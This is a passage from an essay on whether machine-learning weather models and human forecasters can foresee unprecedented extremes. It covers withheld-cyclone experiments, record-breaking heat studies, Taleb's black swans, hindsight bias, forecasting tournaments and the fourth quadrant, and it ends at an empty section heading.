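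Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows how large the errors were. Its winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day. With the full training set, almost all the forecasts predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. With no strong cyclones in the training set, every forecast had Lee weaken and then recover slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. An emergency manager relying on these last forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm and would have had no sign from them that they were wrong.

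The same thing happened with the other storms. If a forecast began while the cyclone was still weak, the model trained without strong cyclones predicted its strengthening reasonably well for about a day. The forecast strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the lowest pressure in the model's tropical training data. If the cyclone was already stronger than that at the start, the model predicted that it would weaken.

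Yet this version did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones, so standard tests would have missed the problem. The random training set rules out a shortage of data as the cause, since removing a quarter of the data did no harm as long as the strong cyclones stayed in.

The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms below 988 hPa from higher latitudes, but the model couldn't apply what it had learned from them to tropical cyclones. Higher-latitude storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses, so low pressure comes with different wind patterns in each.

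The model could transfer much more between oceans. The versions trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean predicted that all the test storms there would strengthen, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong cyclones from that ocean did about as well as the one trained on the full data. Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers, called this "an encouraging finding that was not expected", according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The model's inputs implicitly reveal location, so it could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

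This experiment gives little reason to expect that adding physical laws to the training, as people often suggest, would be enough. Around a real cyclone, the forces from pressure, rotation and wind nearly balance. None of the versions reproduced this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, including the one that forecast strong storms fairly well. The version that failed to forecast strong storms lacked examples of them in its training.

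The experiment covers one type of extreme and one fairly old model, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it in this experiment.

### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

The same question arose with a real storm in April 2024, when floods in Dubai killed five people and cost insurers about $3 billion. In ERA5, the area around the city received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, compared with a 12-hour maximum of 33 millimetres between 1979 and 2020. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined how three data-driven models had forecast the storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted peaks above 50 millimetres. FuXi, a Chinese model, got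 the time and place right but predicted only about 25 millimetres. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, but the puzzle is how GraphCast and AIFS predicted far more rain than the area had received in the past.

The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or learned from stronger storms of the same kind elsewhere. The researchers call the second possibility *translocation*. The training data contained many such storms between 20° and 50° north, with up to 126 millimetres of rain in 12 hours.

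To find out, the researchers briefly retrained GraphCast after capping the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged. A model that extrapolated from local storms should have been unaffected, but the new forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres. GraphCast still predicted the storm's winds and position correctly, and its accuracy on 72 other dates in 2024 hardly changed.

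This is good evidence that the original forecast depended on storms elsewhere. But the storms stayed in the data with their rainfall capped, so training taught GraphCast that a storm with enough moisture for 60 millimetres of rain produces only 30, which could also suppress extrapolation. Removing the storms and training from scratch, as in the cyclone experiment, would be a cleaner test, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

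Having similar storms in the data didn't guarantee a good forecast either. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 millimetres for five storms that each produced 90 or more, although it had trained on even wetter ones. Part of the reason is that training favours blurred forecasts, because a forecast that puts a narrow band of heavy rain slightly in the wrong place counts as wrong twice, once where it predicted rain and once where the rain fell. FuXi predicted about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead and 44 millimetres one day ahead. The training data were the same, so a lack of examples can't explain the difference.

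The researchers call the Dubai storm a *regional* grey swan because it was unprecedented there, but the training data included equally strong storms elsewhere. A *global* grey swan is stronger than any similar event in the training data, regardless of region. The strongest cyclones were global grey swans for the version of FourCastNet trained without them.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests data-driven models on every local record in 2020, because single storms can't show how often the models fail. It compares GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. A record is any value more extreme than all those for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records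 and 53,345 wind records over land. One heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring grid points and on several days, so these aren't all separate events.

The data-driven models generally had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every range, with the largest advantage in forecasts a few days ahead. The data-driven models underestimated how hot, cold or windy the records would be, and they predicted too few records overall. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the old extreme. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018 and concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

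Even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would show much the same pattern. GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather each produce a single forecast that approximates the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature five days from now follows a normal curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. A forecast of 38°C would then be too low by an average of about 3 degrees on days hotter than 40°C, and by about 4.7 degrees on days hotter than 42°C. HRES has less of this problem because it simulates one possible course of the weather instead of averaging several.

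Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting cases by their outcome could distort the results, so they also compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES still did better. It also gave fewer false alarms when both models caught the same share of records. These checks weaken the objection but don't remove it, because they still compare an estimated average with a single simulation.

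The results also depend on the data used to check the forecasts. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. When they checked every model against ERA5, the three data-driven models had smaller errors than HRES in two-day forecasts of hot and cold records, but HRES had the smallest errors when they used ECMWF's operational analysis instead. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset. The evidence for a weakness in data-driven models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

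### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer data-driven models avoid the averaging problem by producing an *ensemble*, a set of possible forecasts. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed a record, the chance of breaking it is about 30 per cent. ECMWF has long produced ensembles with physics-based models, so researchers can compare the two kinds of ensemble directly.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN (also known as WeatherNext 2). It uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and both misses and false alarms raise the score. A 30 per cent forecast scores 0.49 if the record falls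 and 0.09 if it doesn't. For record heat in 2022, forecast three days ahead, FGN's score was 24 per cent better than ECMWF's and GenCast's was 21 per cent better.

The physics-based ensemble missed 39 to 45 per cent of heat records, meaning that the record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. FGN missed 9 to 17 per cent. Much of the physics-based ensemble's problem was a correctable bias, because a simple statistical correction based on its past errors reduced its misses to 9 to 16 per cent, though its Brier score was still worse than FGN's. The gap also shrank when Wessel and colleagues used readings from 5,778 weather stations. GenCast and FGN then missed about half the records, and the uncorrected physics-based ensemble missed just over 60 per cent.

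Datasets disagree about which heat records were broken. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 records at individual places and times, and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast lost most of their advantage when scored against ERA5, and sometimes did worse than the physics-based ensemble. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, did best against ERA5 and worst against the operational analysis.

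Van Velthoven and colleagues separately tested four data-driven ensembles. All four beat the physics-based one on record heat and cold in 2022, with ERA5 taken as the truth. In two-day forecasts, they scored 18 to 34 per cent better for heat and 34 to 41 per cent better for cold on the part of the forecast beyond the old record. Results for wind were mixed. A small version of GenCast did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout, and FGN lost its advantage in ten-day forecasts of the most extreme winds.

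A better score doesn't necessarily mean better warnings. About 99 per cent of FGN's improvement in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record was broken, because it gave fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they are weak evidence that a model can forecast unprecedented heat when it occurs. The best evidence would come from heat records far beyond the old extreme, but the whole sample had only 28 of them.

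### Results from 178 cyclones

FourCastNet's forecasts of tropical cyclones had been weak. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models, GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3, on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They compared the models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in forecasts of up to 15 days.

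To judge the forecast paths, they measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the area around the storm's actual position. They could do this only for storms that appeared in recognisable form in enough of the forecasts, which left 106 storms from the earlier period and 41 from 2025.

| Model | Period | Storms on which it beat the physics-based ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 58 |
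| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 68 |
| GenCast, operational version | 2025 | 78 |
| FGN | 2025 | About 90 |

FGN and the operational GenCast were also better at predicting where the strongest winds would be, but they made those winds too weak. The physics-based ensemble's peak winds were within 10 per cent of ECMWF's analysis on average. The data-driven models may have learned the error from their ERA5 training data, which underestimates cyclone winds. Both models did learn how wind and pressure vary together, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the analysis.

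These results don't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because the models Chalumeau and colleagues tested had trained on decades of cyclones, including very strong ones. Most of the gains were also in forecasting position, which FourCastNet did well even without strong cyclones in its training data. Large-scale winds steer a storm, and those winds aren't rare. Unusual paths may be harder. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone paths overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Chalumeau and colleagues also chose only storms that had formed, so they couldn't count false alarms about storms that never did.

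Better data seem to fix at least part of the problem with wind speeds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on both global weather and a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as leading operational models' forecasts with lead times at least a day shorter. The added cyclone data help with storms that the record describes badly, but a database of past cyclones can't include one stronger than any in history.

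### Supplying the missing extremes

Physics-based models can simulate extremes that have never happened, but it takes a great deal of computing to produce a few by chance. *Rare-event sampling* reduces the cost by concentrating on the most promising simulations. Suppose a heatwave has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing, and that it develops in four stages, each of which one simulation in ten gets through. One version of the method works as follows:

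1. Run 1,000 simulations through the first stage and stop the 900 or so that show no sign of the heatwave.
2. Make ten copies of each of the remaining 100, with tiny changes so that they develop differently.
3. Run these 1,000 copies through the next stage, and repeat until the end.

The 4,000 runs, each covering only one stage, produce about 100 simulations of the heatwave. Ordinary simulation would need about a million complete runs to produce as many. Multiplying together the fractions of simulations that passed each stage also gives the heatwave's probability. However, many of the 100 heatwaves descend from the same few starting simulations, so they vary less than 100 independent ones would.

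The hard part is predicting early which simulations are promising. Sun and colleagues suggest that a fast data-driven model could make this prediction while a physics-based model simulates the weather. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines a data-driven model with PlaSim, a relatively simple global climate model. This division makes sense because a poor prediction wastes computing time but doesn't limit how extreme the physics-based simulations can become.

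Hakim and Agrawal turned a simulated Hurricane Fiona towards the American coast by starting from the outcome they wanted. They wrote a formula for how far a simulated storm was from that outcome. A computer then worked backwards through the weather model to find which small changes to the starting conditions would bring the storm closer to it, and repeated the process. This is *gradient descent*, which developers also use to train neural networks, but here it adjusted the starting weather instead of the model. The method produced similar storms from four other Atlantic hurricanes.

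Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data. Since the method gives no probabilities, a developer would have to decide how many to include, and a model trained on too many might forecast disasters too often. Simulated storms can also pass on the faults of the model that produced them. The FourCastNet experiment is encouraging because it shows that real examples of strong cyclones help, but it doesn't show that simulated ones would help as much.

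Forecasters can also combine the two kinds of model. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a test on the floods in North China in July 2023. Researchers ran a detailed physics-based model of the region and took the weather at its edges from Pangu-Weather, a data-driven model, instead of from an American physics-based model. This extended useful forecasts of rainfall above 400 millimetres from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days. The data-driven model supplied the large-scale weather, which it forecasts well, and the physics-based model calculated the local extreme.

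### Withholding events as a standard test

Sun and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a model can forecast unprecedented extremes should have to prove it. Developers could do this by withholding the same set of famous storms from every new model, training it from scratch and publishing its forecasts of them. The design of the FourCastNet experiment suggests several conditions for a fair test:

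- Withhold similar events as well. A model that has seen dozens of other strong hurricanes can forecast Katrina without extrapolating.
- Remove the weather just before each event if the training uses it to predict the event. Sun and colleagues removed two earlier samples for this reason.
- Train another version with the same amount of ordinary weather removed, to separate the effect of losing the extremes from that of losing data.

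The main obstacle is computing time. Each copy of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four high-end processors, so the 25 copies used about 700 processor-days, and larger models would need far more. Sun and colleagues suggest a second kind of test, using hundreds of years of simulated weather from a physics-based climate model. Researchers would train a data-driven model on a short part of the simulation and check whether it reproduces the extremes in the rest.

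Researchers have also used withheld events to test models that generate storms. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which produces sequences of rainfall maps. Its developers excluded from its training data the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each storm from its initial rainfall, and many were longer or more intense than any storm in the training data. StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict. The developers had told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict whether one is coming.

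### Absent everywhere or only in one place

Most of the records in these evaluations were unprecedented only locally. In July 2022, London broke its July record with temperatures that are ordinary in southern Spain, and a global model is trained on data from both places. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that a new local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data. A model can therefore score well on local records and still fail completely on an event that has no counterpart anywhere. Of the studies here, only the FourCastNet experiment removed a whole class of extreme weather from the training data worldwide, and the model then failed badly.

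The fifth premise is therefore too broad. A short local record is a much smaller handicap if the model can learn from events elsewhere in the world, which helps regions with few weather stations. But those events have to develop through the same mechanism, as the Dubai storm's counterparts did. FourCastNet learned nothing useful about tropical cyclones from deep storms at higher latitudes, even though those storms had similarly low pressure.

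A model can learn about record heat in London from data on Spain, but it has nowhere hotter to learn from when the hottest places on Earth set records. Nor can it learn from another ocean about a cyclone stronger than any on record. As the climate warms, more extremes may have no precedent anywhere. A physics-based model can still be wrong about them, but its equations don't limit its forecasts to the highest past value.

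## Whether black swans are unforeseeable or unheeded

Meteorologists have equations that can simulate a storm that has never happened, but nobody has comparable equations for a banking panic. In finance, politics and public health, the sixth premise, that no other source of knowledge fills the gap in the data, depends mostly on whether people foresee the event. Many of Taleb's critics believe that somebody nearly always does and that the people in charge ignore the warning.

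### The case that somebody knew

Kutler (2021), in *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, an article for a risk managers' association, lists disasters that followed largely unheeded warnings, including the financial crisis of 2008, Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Fukushima and Covid-19. The strategist Michele Wucker calls an obvious danger that people ignore a "gray rhino", and says she has lost count of the crises that people called black swans despite plentiful warnings. Michael Mainelli, who runs a consultancy, notes that pandemics were already on the standard lists of global risks. He thinks the analysis was fine and the failure was in not assigning responsibility and money.

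In *Recognizing When Black Swans Aren't*, Werther (2013) accepts that some events are unpredictable with present methods, but thinks Taleb's success has led people to call many rare events black swans when they could partly foresee them. He expects models to mislead most at the extremes. He argues that analysts with a broad knowledge of history, politics and psychology can do better because they notice when relationships within a society or a market are shifting. The Society of Actuaries sponsored the essay but doesn't endorse his views.

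His evidence for such skill is weak. He says that if forecasting complex events were impossible, it would be hard to explain why some stock analysts have won "Best on the Street" awards six, seven or eight times. But if one analyst in ten won each year purely by luck, about 11 out of 5,000 would still win at least six times in 15 years. A talent for picking shares in ordinary years is also little evidence of an ability to foresee a crash.

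### The crisis of 2007–09

Taleb doesn't call the financial crisis a black swan, at least for an observer who had looked closely at how unreliable the usual measures of risk were. He complains that only a few of the hundreds of thousands of professionals involved considered a total collapse of the banking system. His own warnings and those of the economist Nouriel Roubini were ignored and often ridiculed. He agrees with his critics up to this point, but adds that no official forecast came close to the outcome and that even the institutions that issued warnings badly underestimated it.

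Taleb warned that the financial system was vulnerable without identifying what would trigger its collapse. MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan* includes an extract from a 2009 review by G. L. Musgrave, who rejects the idea that the book predicted the financial crisis. Taleb had argued that such a crisis could occur, but he refused to give readers a list of future black swans. Roubini was more specific, telling economists at the International Monetary Fund in September 2006 that a housing bust would cause a deep recession and endanger large financial institutions.

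Foresight can also be partial. A warning can be right about the kind of event but wrong about its date or size, and an error about size was enough to endanger Morgan Stanley.

### Covid-19

In March 2020, Taleb told Bloomberg that the pandemic was a white swan and that companies and governments had no excuse for being unprepared, according to Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* (2020). Strong Towns' *Not a Black Swan* notes that he had already co-written a paper warning that the spread would be "nonlinear" and potentially severe. The paper was dated 26 January, about six weeks before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, disagree with Taleb about much else but also place Covid-19 closer to white than to black.

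The record supports those who say the COVID-19 pandemic was foreseeable. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. If such events occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any decade is about one in three, which anybody could have worked out in 2019. *Coronavirus* (Kay, 2020) includes extracts from a book Kay had finished before the outbreak, in which he told readers to expect an epidemic caused by a virus that did not yet exist.

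None of this would have been enough to predict the year, the virus or the death toll. Danco (2020), in *Black Swan Events*, agrees that plenty of people saw a pandemic coming, but he knew of nobody who had foreseen what would happen if every small business closed at once for months. French electricity forecasters could likewise have expected a pandemic within their careers without knowing that it would make Monday's electricity demand look like Saturday's. An event can therefore be foreseeable in general terms but still be a black swan in its details.

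### Can anyone refute the label?

This flexibility leads to a more serious charge, that a definition relative to the observer can never be wrong, because even if somebody foresaw an event, it was still a black swan for everyone who didn't. Taleb says that September 11 was definitely a black swan. The risk firm Aon, in a report that Kutler describes, calls it grey because the threat of a large attack by al-Qaeda was well known. Taleb and Aon could agree on all the facts, since officials knew of the threat but not the plan.

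Kay avoids the problem by defining a true black swan more strictly, as something people can't conceive of beforehand, such as the wheel before its invention. Nobody could have estimated the probability of the wheel without first inventing it. This definition is clearer, but it excludes market crashes, pandemics and most other things risk managers worry about.

Taleb answers by making testable claims about the statistical properties of events rather than about individual events. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, say that the central misunderstanding of *The Black Swan* concerns events that can't be predicted even though their properties are stable and well known. On their view, people can know that pandemic deaths are fat-tailed without being able to forecast the toll of the next pandemic. Claims about such properties can be refuted,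 as when a single extreme event shows that a quantity is not thin-tailed.

That rescues the theory of fat tails but not the label, which stays untestable unless somebody recorded the observer's beliefs beforehand.

### What the statisticians objected to

In 2007, *The American Statistician* published three articles on Taleb's *The Black Swan* and a reply from Taleb. MacTutor gives extracts from all four. In one article, Robert Lund agreed that extremes often matter more than averages, but called Taleb reckless and prone to overstatement. He discussed a Las Vegas example in which the largest losses, including one from the kidnapping of a casino owner's daughter, had nothing to do with gambling. Lund asked what exactly the model was supposed to describe and what the data represented.

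This objection is fair because a model of roulette isn't wrong for leaving out kidnappers. But the owner needs to know his total risk, and with a precise model of the tables, he may believe he already knows it. Anyone who worked in security could also have foreseen the kidnapping, so it fits the "unheeded" side at least as well as Taleb's.

Journal editors Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe recommended Taleb's book for its ideas but not necessarily its accuracy. They accused him of breaking his own rule by judging all statisticians from a small, biased sample. Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, thought him "maybe 20 percent wrong" and found little in the rest that was new to statisticians.

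Taleb replied that he criticised statistics only in a narrow but consequential set of cases, such as pricing derivatives, whose value often depends on squares or cubes of other quantities. He praised its success with measurement errors, gambling and quantum mechanics, and in uses where mistakes do little harm. This position is much more modest, and much easier to defend, than his description of the bell curve in the book as a "Great Intellectual Fraud". It does not settle whether people with other kinds of knowledge can foresee the extremes that statistics misses.

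### Hindsight bias

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, and it closely matches the third attribute in Taleb's definition. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Participants read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then gave probabilities for four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group was not told how the war ended, and each of the other four was told that a different one of these outcomes had happened.

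People who had not been told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding figures were about 21 and 38 per cent. Better knowledge of history can't explain these increases, because the reported outcomes contradicted one another and most of the informed groups had therefore read something false. Participants were largely unaware that the outcome they read had influenced them.

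People also misremember their own forecasts. In Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen*, students estimated the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their estimates. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence reports that after three to six months, 84 per cent of them remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

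*Hindsight bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject. Fischhoff's original experiment has a weaker record. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a FORRT page that tracks replications, lists one success, a 2021 study with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them in 2025. The bias is therefore better established than the exact size of the effect Fischhoff found.

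Hindsight bias weakens any claim that a disaster was obvious, including Taleb's claim that a careful observer would have seen the financial crisis coming. However, he did publish his warnings in advance, in his book and his January 2020 paper.

Hindsight also makes the one correct warning stand out from the false ones. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early research, Fischhoff credits Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor. The study showed how people later blamed the naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

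Suppose 100 commentators know nothing about the future, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of predicting a crash in any given year. When a crash comes, the chance that at least one of them predicted it for that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. Over 20 years with a single crash, the commentators will issue about 100 warnings, and about 95 of them will be false. The fact that somebody predicted an event is therefore almost no evidence that others should have listened.

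Some warnings deserve more weight than others because people can check their reasoning before the event. TEPCO's estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami at Fukushima, for example, started from a specified earthquake scenario. A commentator who predicts a market collapse every year offers nothing comparable to check.

### Forecasting tournaments

People can't revise a forecast in hindsight once it has been written down and scored. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes competitions that use this principle, in which people, teams or algorithms give probabilities for future events. The best known were sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Philip Tetlock's team identified the most accurate entrants, whom it called superforecasters. It also trained forecasters and combined their estimates. On more than 400 questions over four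 years, the team's Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of a control group, rival research teams and a market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

This is good evidence that some people can forecast politics better than others, but it doesn't tell us about black swans, because the organisers chose questions whose answers experts considered between 10 and 90 per cent likely. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2022. They wrote that nobody had tested whether their methods could produce teams able to handle extreme risks, and that there were sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

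In their own illustration, a superforecaster who predicts half of the events that occur raises a false alarm in 16 per cent of the cases where nothing happens, compared with 31 per cent for an ordinary forecaster. If the event occurs in one case in 1,000, the superforecaster gives about 320 false alarms for every correct warning, and the ordinary forecaster about 620. Part of the difficulty is that few governments would evacuate a city on a warning so likely to be false, even though the superforecaster's skill is real.

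It is also very hard to find out who is good at forecasting rare events. A forecaster who correctly gives each event a chance of one in 1,000 has an expected Brier score only one millionth better than one who always says zero. That advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 16,000 independent questions. Luck matters even for ordinary events. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the gap between their average scores over N questions can have a standard deviation of up to δ/√N due to chance. For 64 yes-or-no questions and a δ of 0.1, this is 0.0125. The paper's author won a tournament on 64 World Cup matches by 0.002.

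A forecaster who always says zero would fare badly much sooner under a logarithmic score, because the penalty for ruling out something that happens is infinite. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this kind of scoring for extreme risks.

### Right about the odds, wrong about the cost

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) argues that scoring binary forecasts measures the wrong thing. He describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. The prediction and the bet are consistent if the market has a 90 per cent chance of rising 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of falling 20 per cent, because it will probably rise but the average change is a loss of 1.1 per cent.

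The same gap can ruin a forecaster who is *well calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as she says they will. Suppose she says every month that there is a 1 per cent chance of a market crash, and crashes do come in one month in 100. She sells insurance against crashes that pays out at least $100 million. She multiplies that minimum by 1 per cent, estimates that the cover costs her $1 million a month, and charges $1.5 million.

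Suppose payouts follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.25. The average payout is then five times the smallest, or $500 million, so the cover costs her an average of $5 million a month, $3.5 million more than she collects. After 100 months she has collected $150 million in premiums. There is a 37 per cent chance that no crash has happened, in which case she appears skilled. If one has, there is a 60 per cent chance that it cost more than all her premiums.

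She could do better by also forecasting the chance of payouts above $200 million, $400 million and so on. But even perfect forecasts for every level up to $1.6 billion would miss $200 million of the $500 million average. That $200 million comes from the amounts by which the largest payouts exceed $1.6 billion. With thin tails, the missing amount would be negligible.

*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) adds that a small error in an event's probability can become a large error in its estimated size. Under a power law, the size exceeded with probability P is proportional to P^(−1/α). Cirillo and Taleb's pandemic estimate implies an α of about 0.62, so halving the probability roughly triples the size. The paper also notes that "war" is not a well-defined event for this purpose, because a war can kill 200 people or a million.

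### Do policymakers need the odds?

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that they had never set out to measure extreme risks. They wanted to help intelligence analysts with questions whose answers would soon be known, and they consider the two programmes complementary. For example, accurate forecasts of small naval clashes might give early warning of a large war.

Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb needs probabilities. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo admit that some risk claims are frivolous, and restrict their precautions to systemic risks from processes that multiply, as infections do. But people have also told frightening stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Somebody has to judge which stories are too improbable to act on, and Tetlock and colleagues would prefer that person to have a track record. This seems right, because the judgement that a threat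 belongs to Taleb's dangerous class could also be mistaken.

Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if his estimate of the chance of a pandemic the next year had risen from 1 to 10 per cent. If preparations cost $10 billion and would prevent $500 billion of losses in a pandemic, their expected benefit is $5 billion at 1 per cent and $50 billion at 10 per cent, so preparing is worthwhile only at the higher estimate. But if the preventable loss averages $5 trillion, preparing is worthwhile at either probability, and the better forecast doesn't change the decision. Forecasters are most useful when the possible damage is roughly known, which it often isn't when the tails are very fat.

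Taleb, Richman and colleagues rejected the truce. They doubted that refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent would help anyone, and denied that skill with probabilities is any guide to expected losses. The denial goes too far, since an expected loss depends on the probability of the event as well as the size of the loss. They were also inconsistent about evidence. They answered Tetlock and colleagues' challenge to publish the results of Taleb's investment strategies by calling it unscientific to judge a general claim by one track record, but then asked why the forecasters weren't rich.

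### Forecasts of catastrophe, human and artificial

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the largest risks, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find. In a tournament held that year, whose first results Tetlock (2025) published with Ezra Karger and others, participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at about 1 per cent and the median specialist at about 6 per cent, but nobody can score these estimates in time for the scores to be useful.

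AI systems have also entered ordinary forecasting tournaments. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters still led the best language model in October 2025, with a Brier score of about 0.08 to the model's 0.10. The institute projected from the trend that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, ahead of most of the human entrants. Neither result measures skill at forecasting rare disasters, because organizers who must rank entrants within months need questions that ordinary events will settle.

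An AI system could, in a day, answer 16,000 questions about one-in-1,000 events, which no human panel would do. The score would still depend on about 16 of those events happening, and 16 questions about the same war would provide little more evidence than one.

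## Acting when the event cannot be forecast

People can't check forecasts of very rare disasters soon enough to learn who makes good ones, but they can often choose how much they would lose in such a disaster. Taleb therefore advises people to put less effort into improving forecasts and more into changing what depends on them.

### The fourth quadrant

In his 2008 essay, Taleb sorts decisions by whether the quantity involved has thin or fat tails and by whether the payoff is simple or complex. A simple payoff depends only on whether something happens. A complex payoff also depends on how large the event is. Here is one example of each combination:

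| | Simple payoff | Complex payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | A $10 bet that the next passenger to board a plane weighs over 80 kilograms | An airline's fuel bill, which depends on the passengers' total weight |
| Fat tails | A $10 bet that the next pandemic will kill over a million people | A promise to pay $1,000 for every death in the next pandemic |

The bottom-right cell is the *fourth quadrant*. Taleb thinks people can use the best available model in the other three cells but should not rely on any model in this one. The person with the $10 bet gets the same result whether two million or 100 million people die, but the person who promised $1,000 a death would owe $2 billion in the first case and $100 billion in the second. Taleb also treats a quantity as fat-tailed if nobody knows what its tails are like, which is cautious but puts a great many decisions in the fourth quadrant.

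His advice is to move from the bottom-right cell towards the bottom-left by limiting the payoff. In the example of the insurance against market crashes, payouts start at $100 million and average $500 million if the tail exponent is 1.25, or $1.1 billion if it is 1.1. A few dozen crashes would not be enough to tell those exponents apart. If the insurer caps each payout at $400 million, the averages become $217 million and $229 million, so not knowing the exponent hardly matters.

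Taleb notes that many capped claims can add up to a loss almost as bad as an uncapped one. This would happen if a single crash triggered them all. A cap also shifts danger to the customer, who bears any loss above it.

Surprises can bring gains as well as losses, and only the losses need a limit. A biotechnology company mostly faces good surprises and a bank mostly faces bad ones, so Taleb recommends a "barbell" for investors, with most of their money in very safe assets and a little in very risky ones. Someone with 90 per cent in short-term government debt and 10 per cent in start-ups can lose about a tenth of her money but could gain many times that. Borrowing, by contrast, magnifies losses. If a fund has $10 of assets for every $1 of its own money, a 10 per cent fall in their value wipes it out.

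### Ruin under repetition

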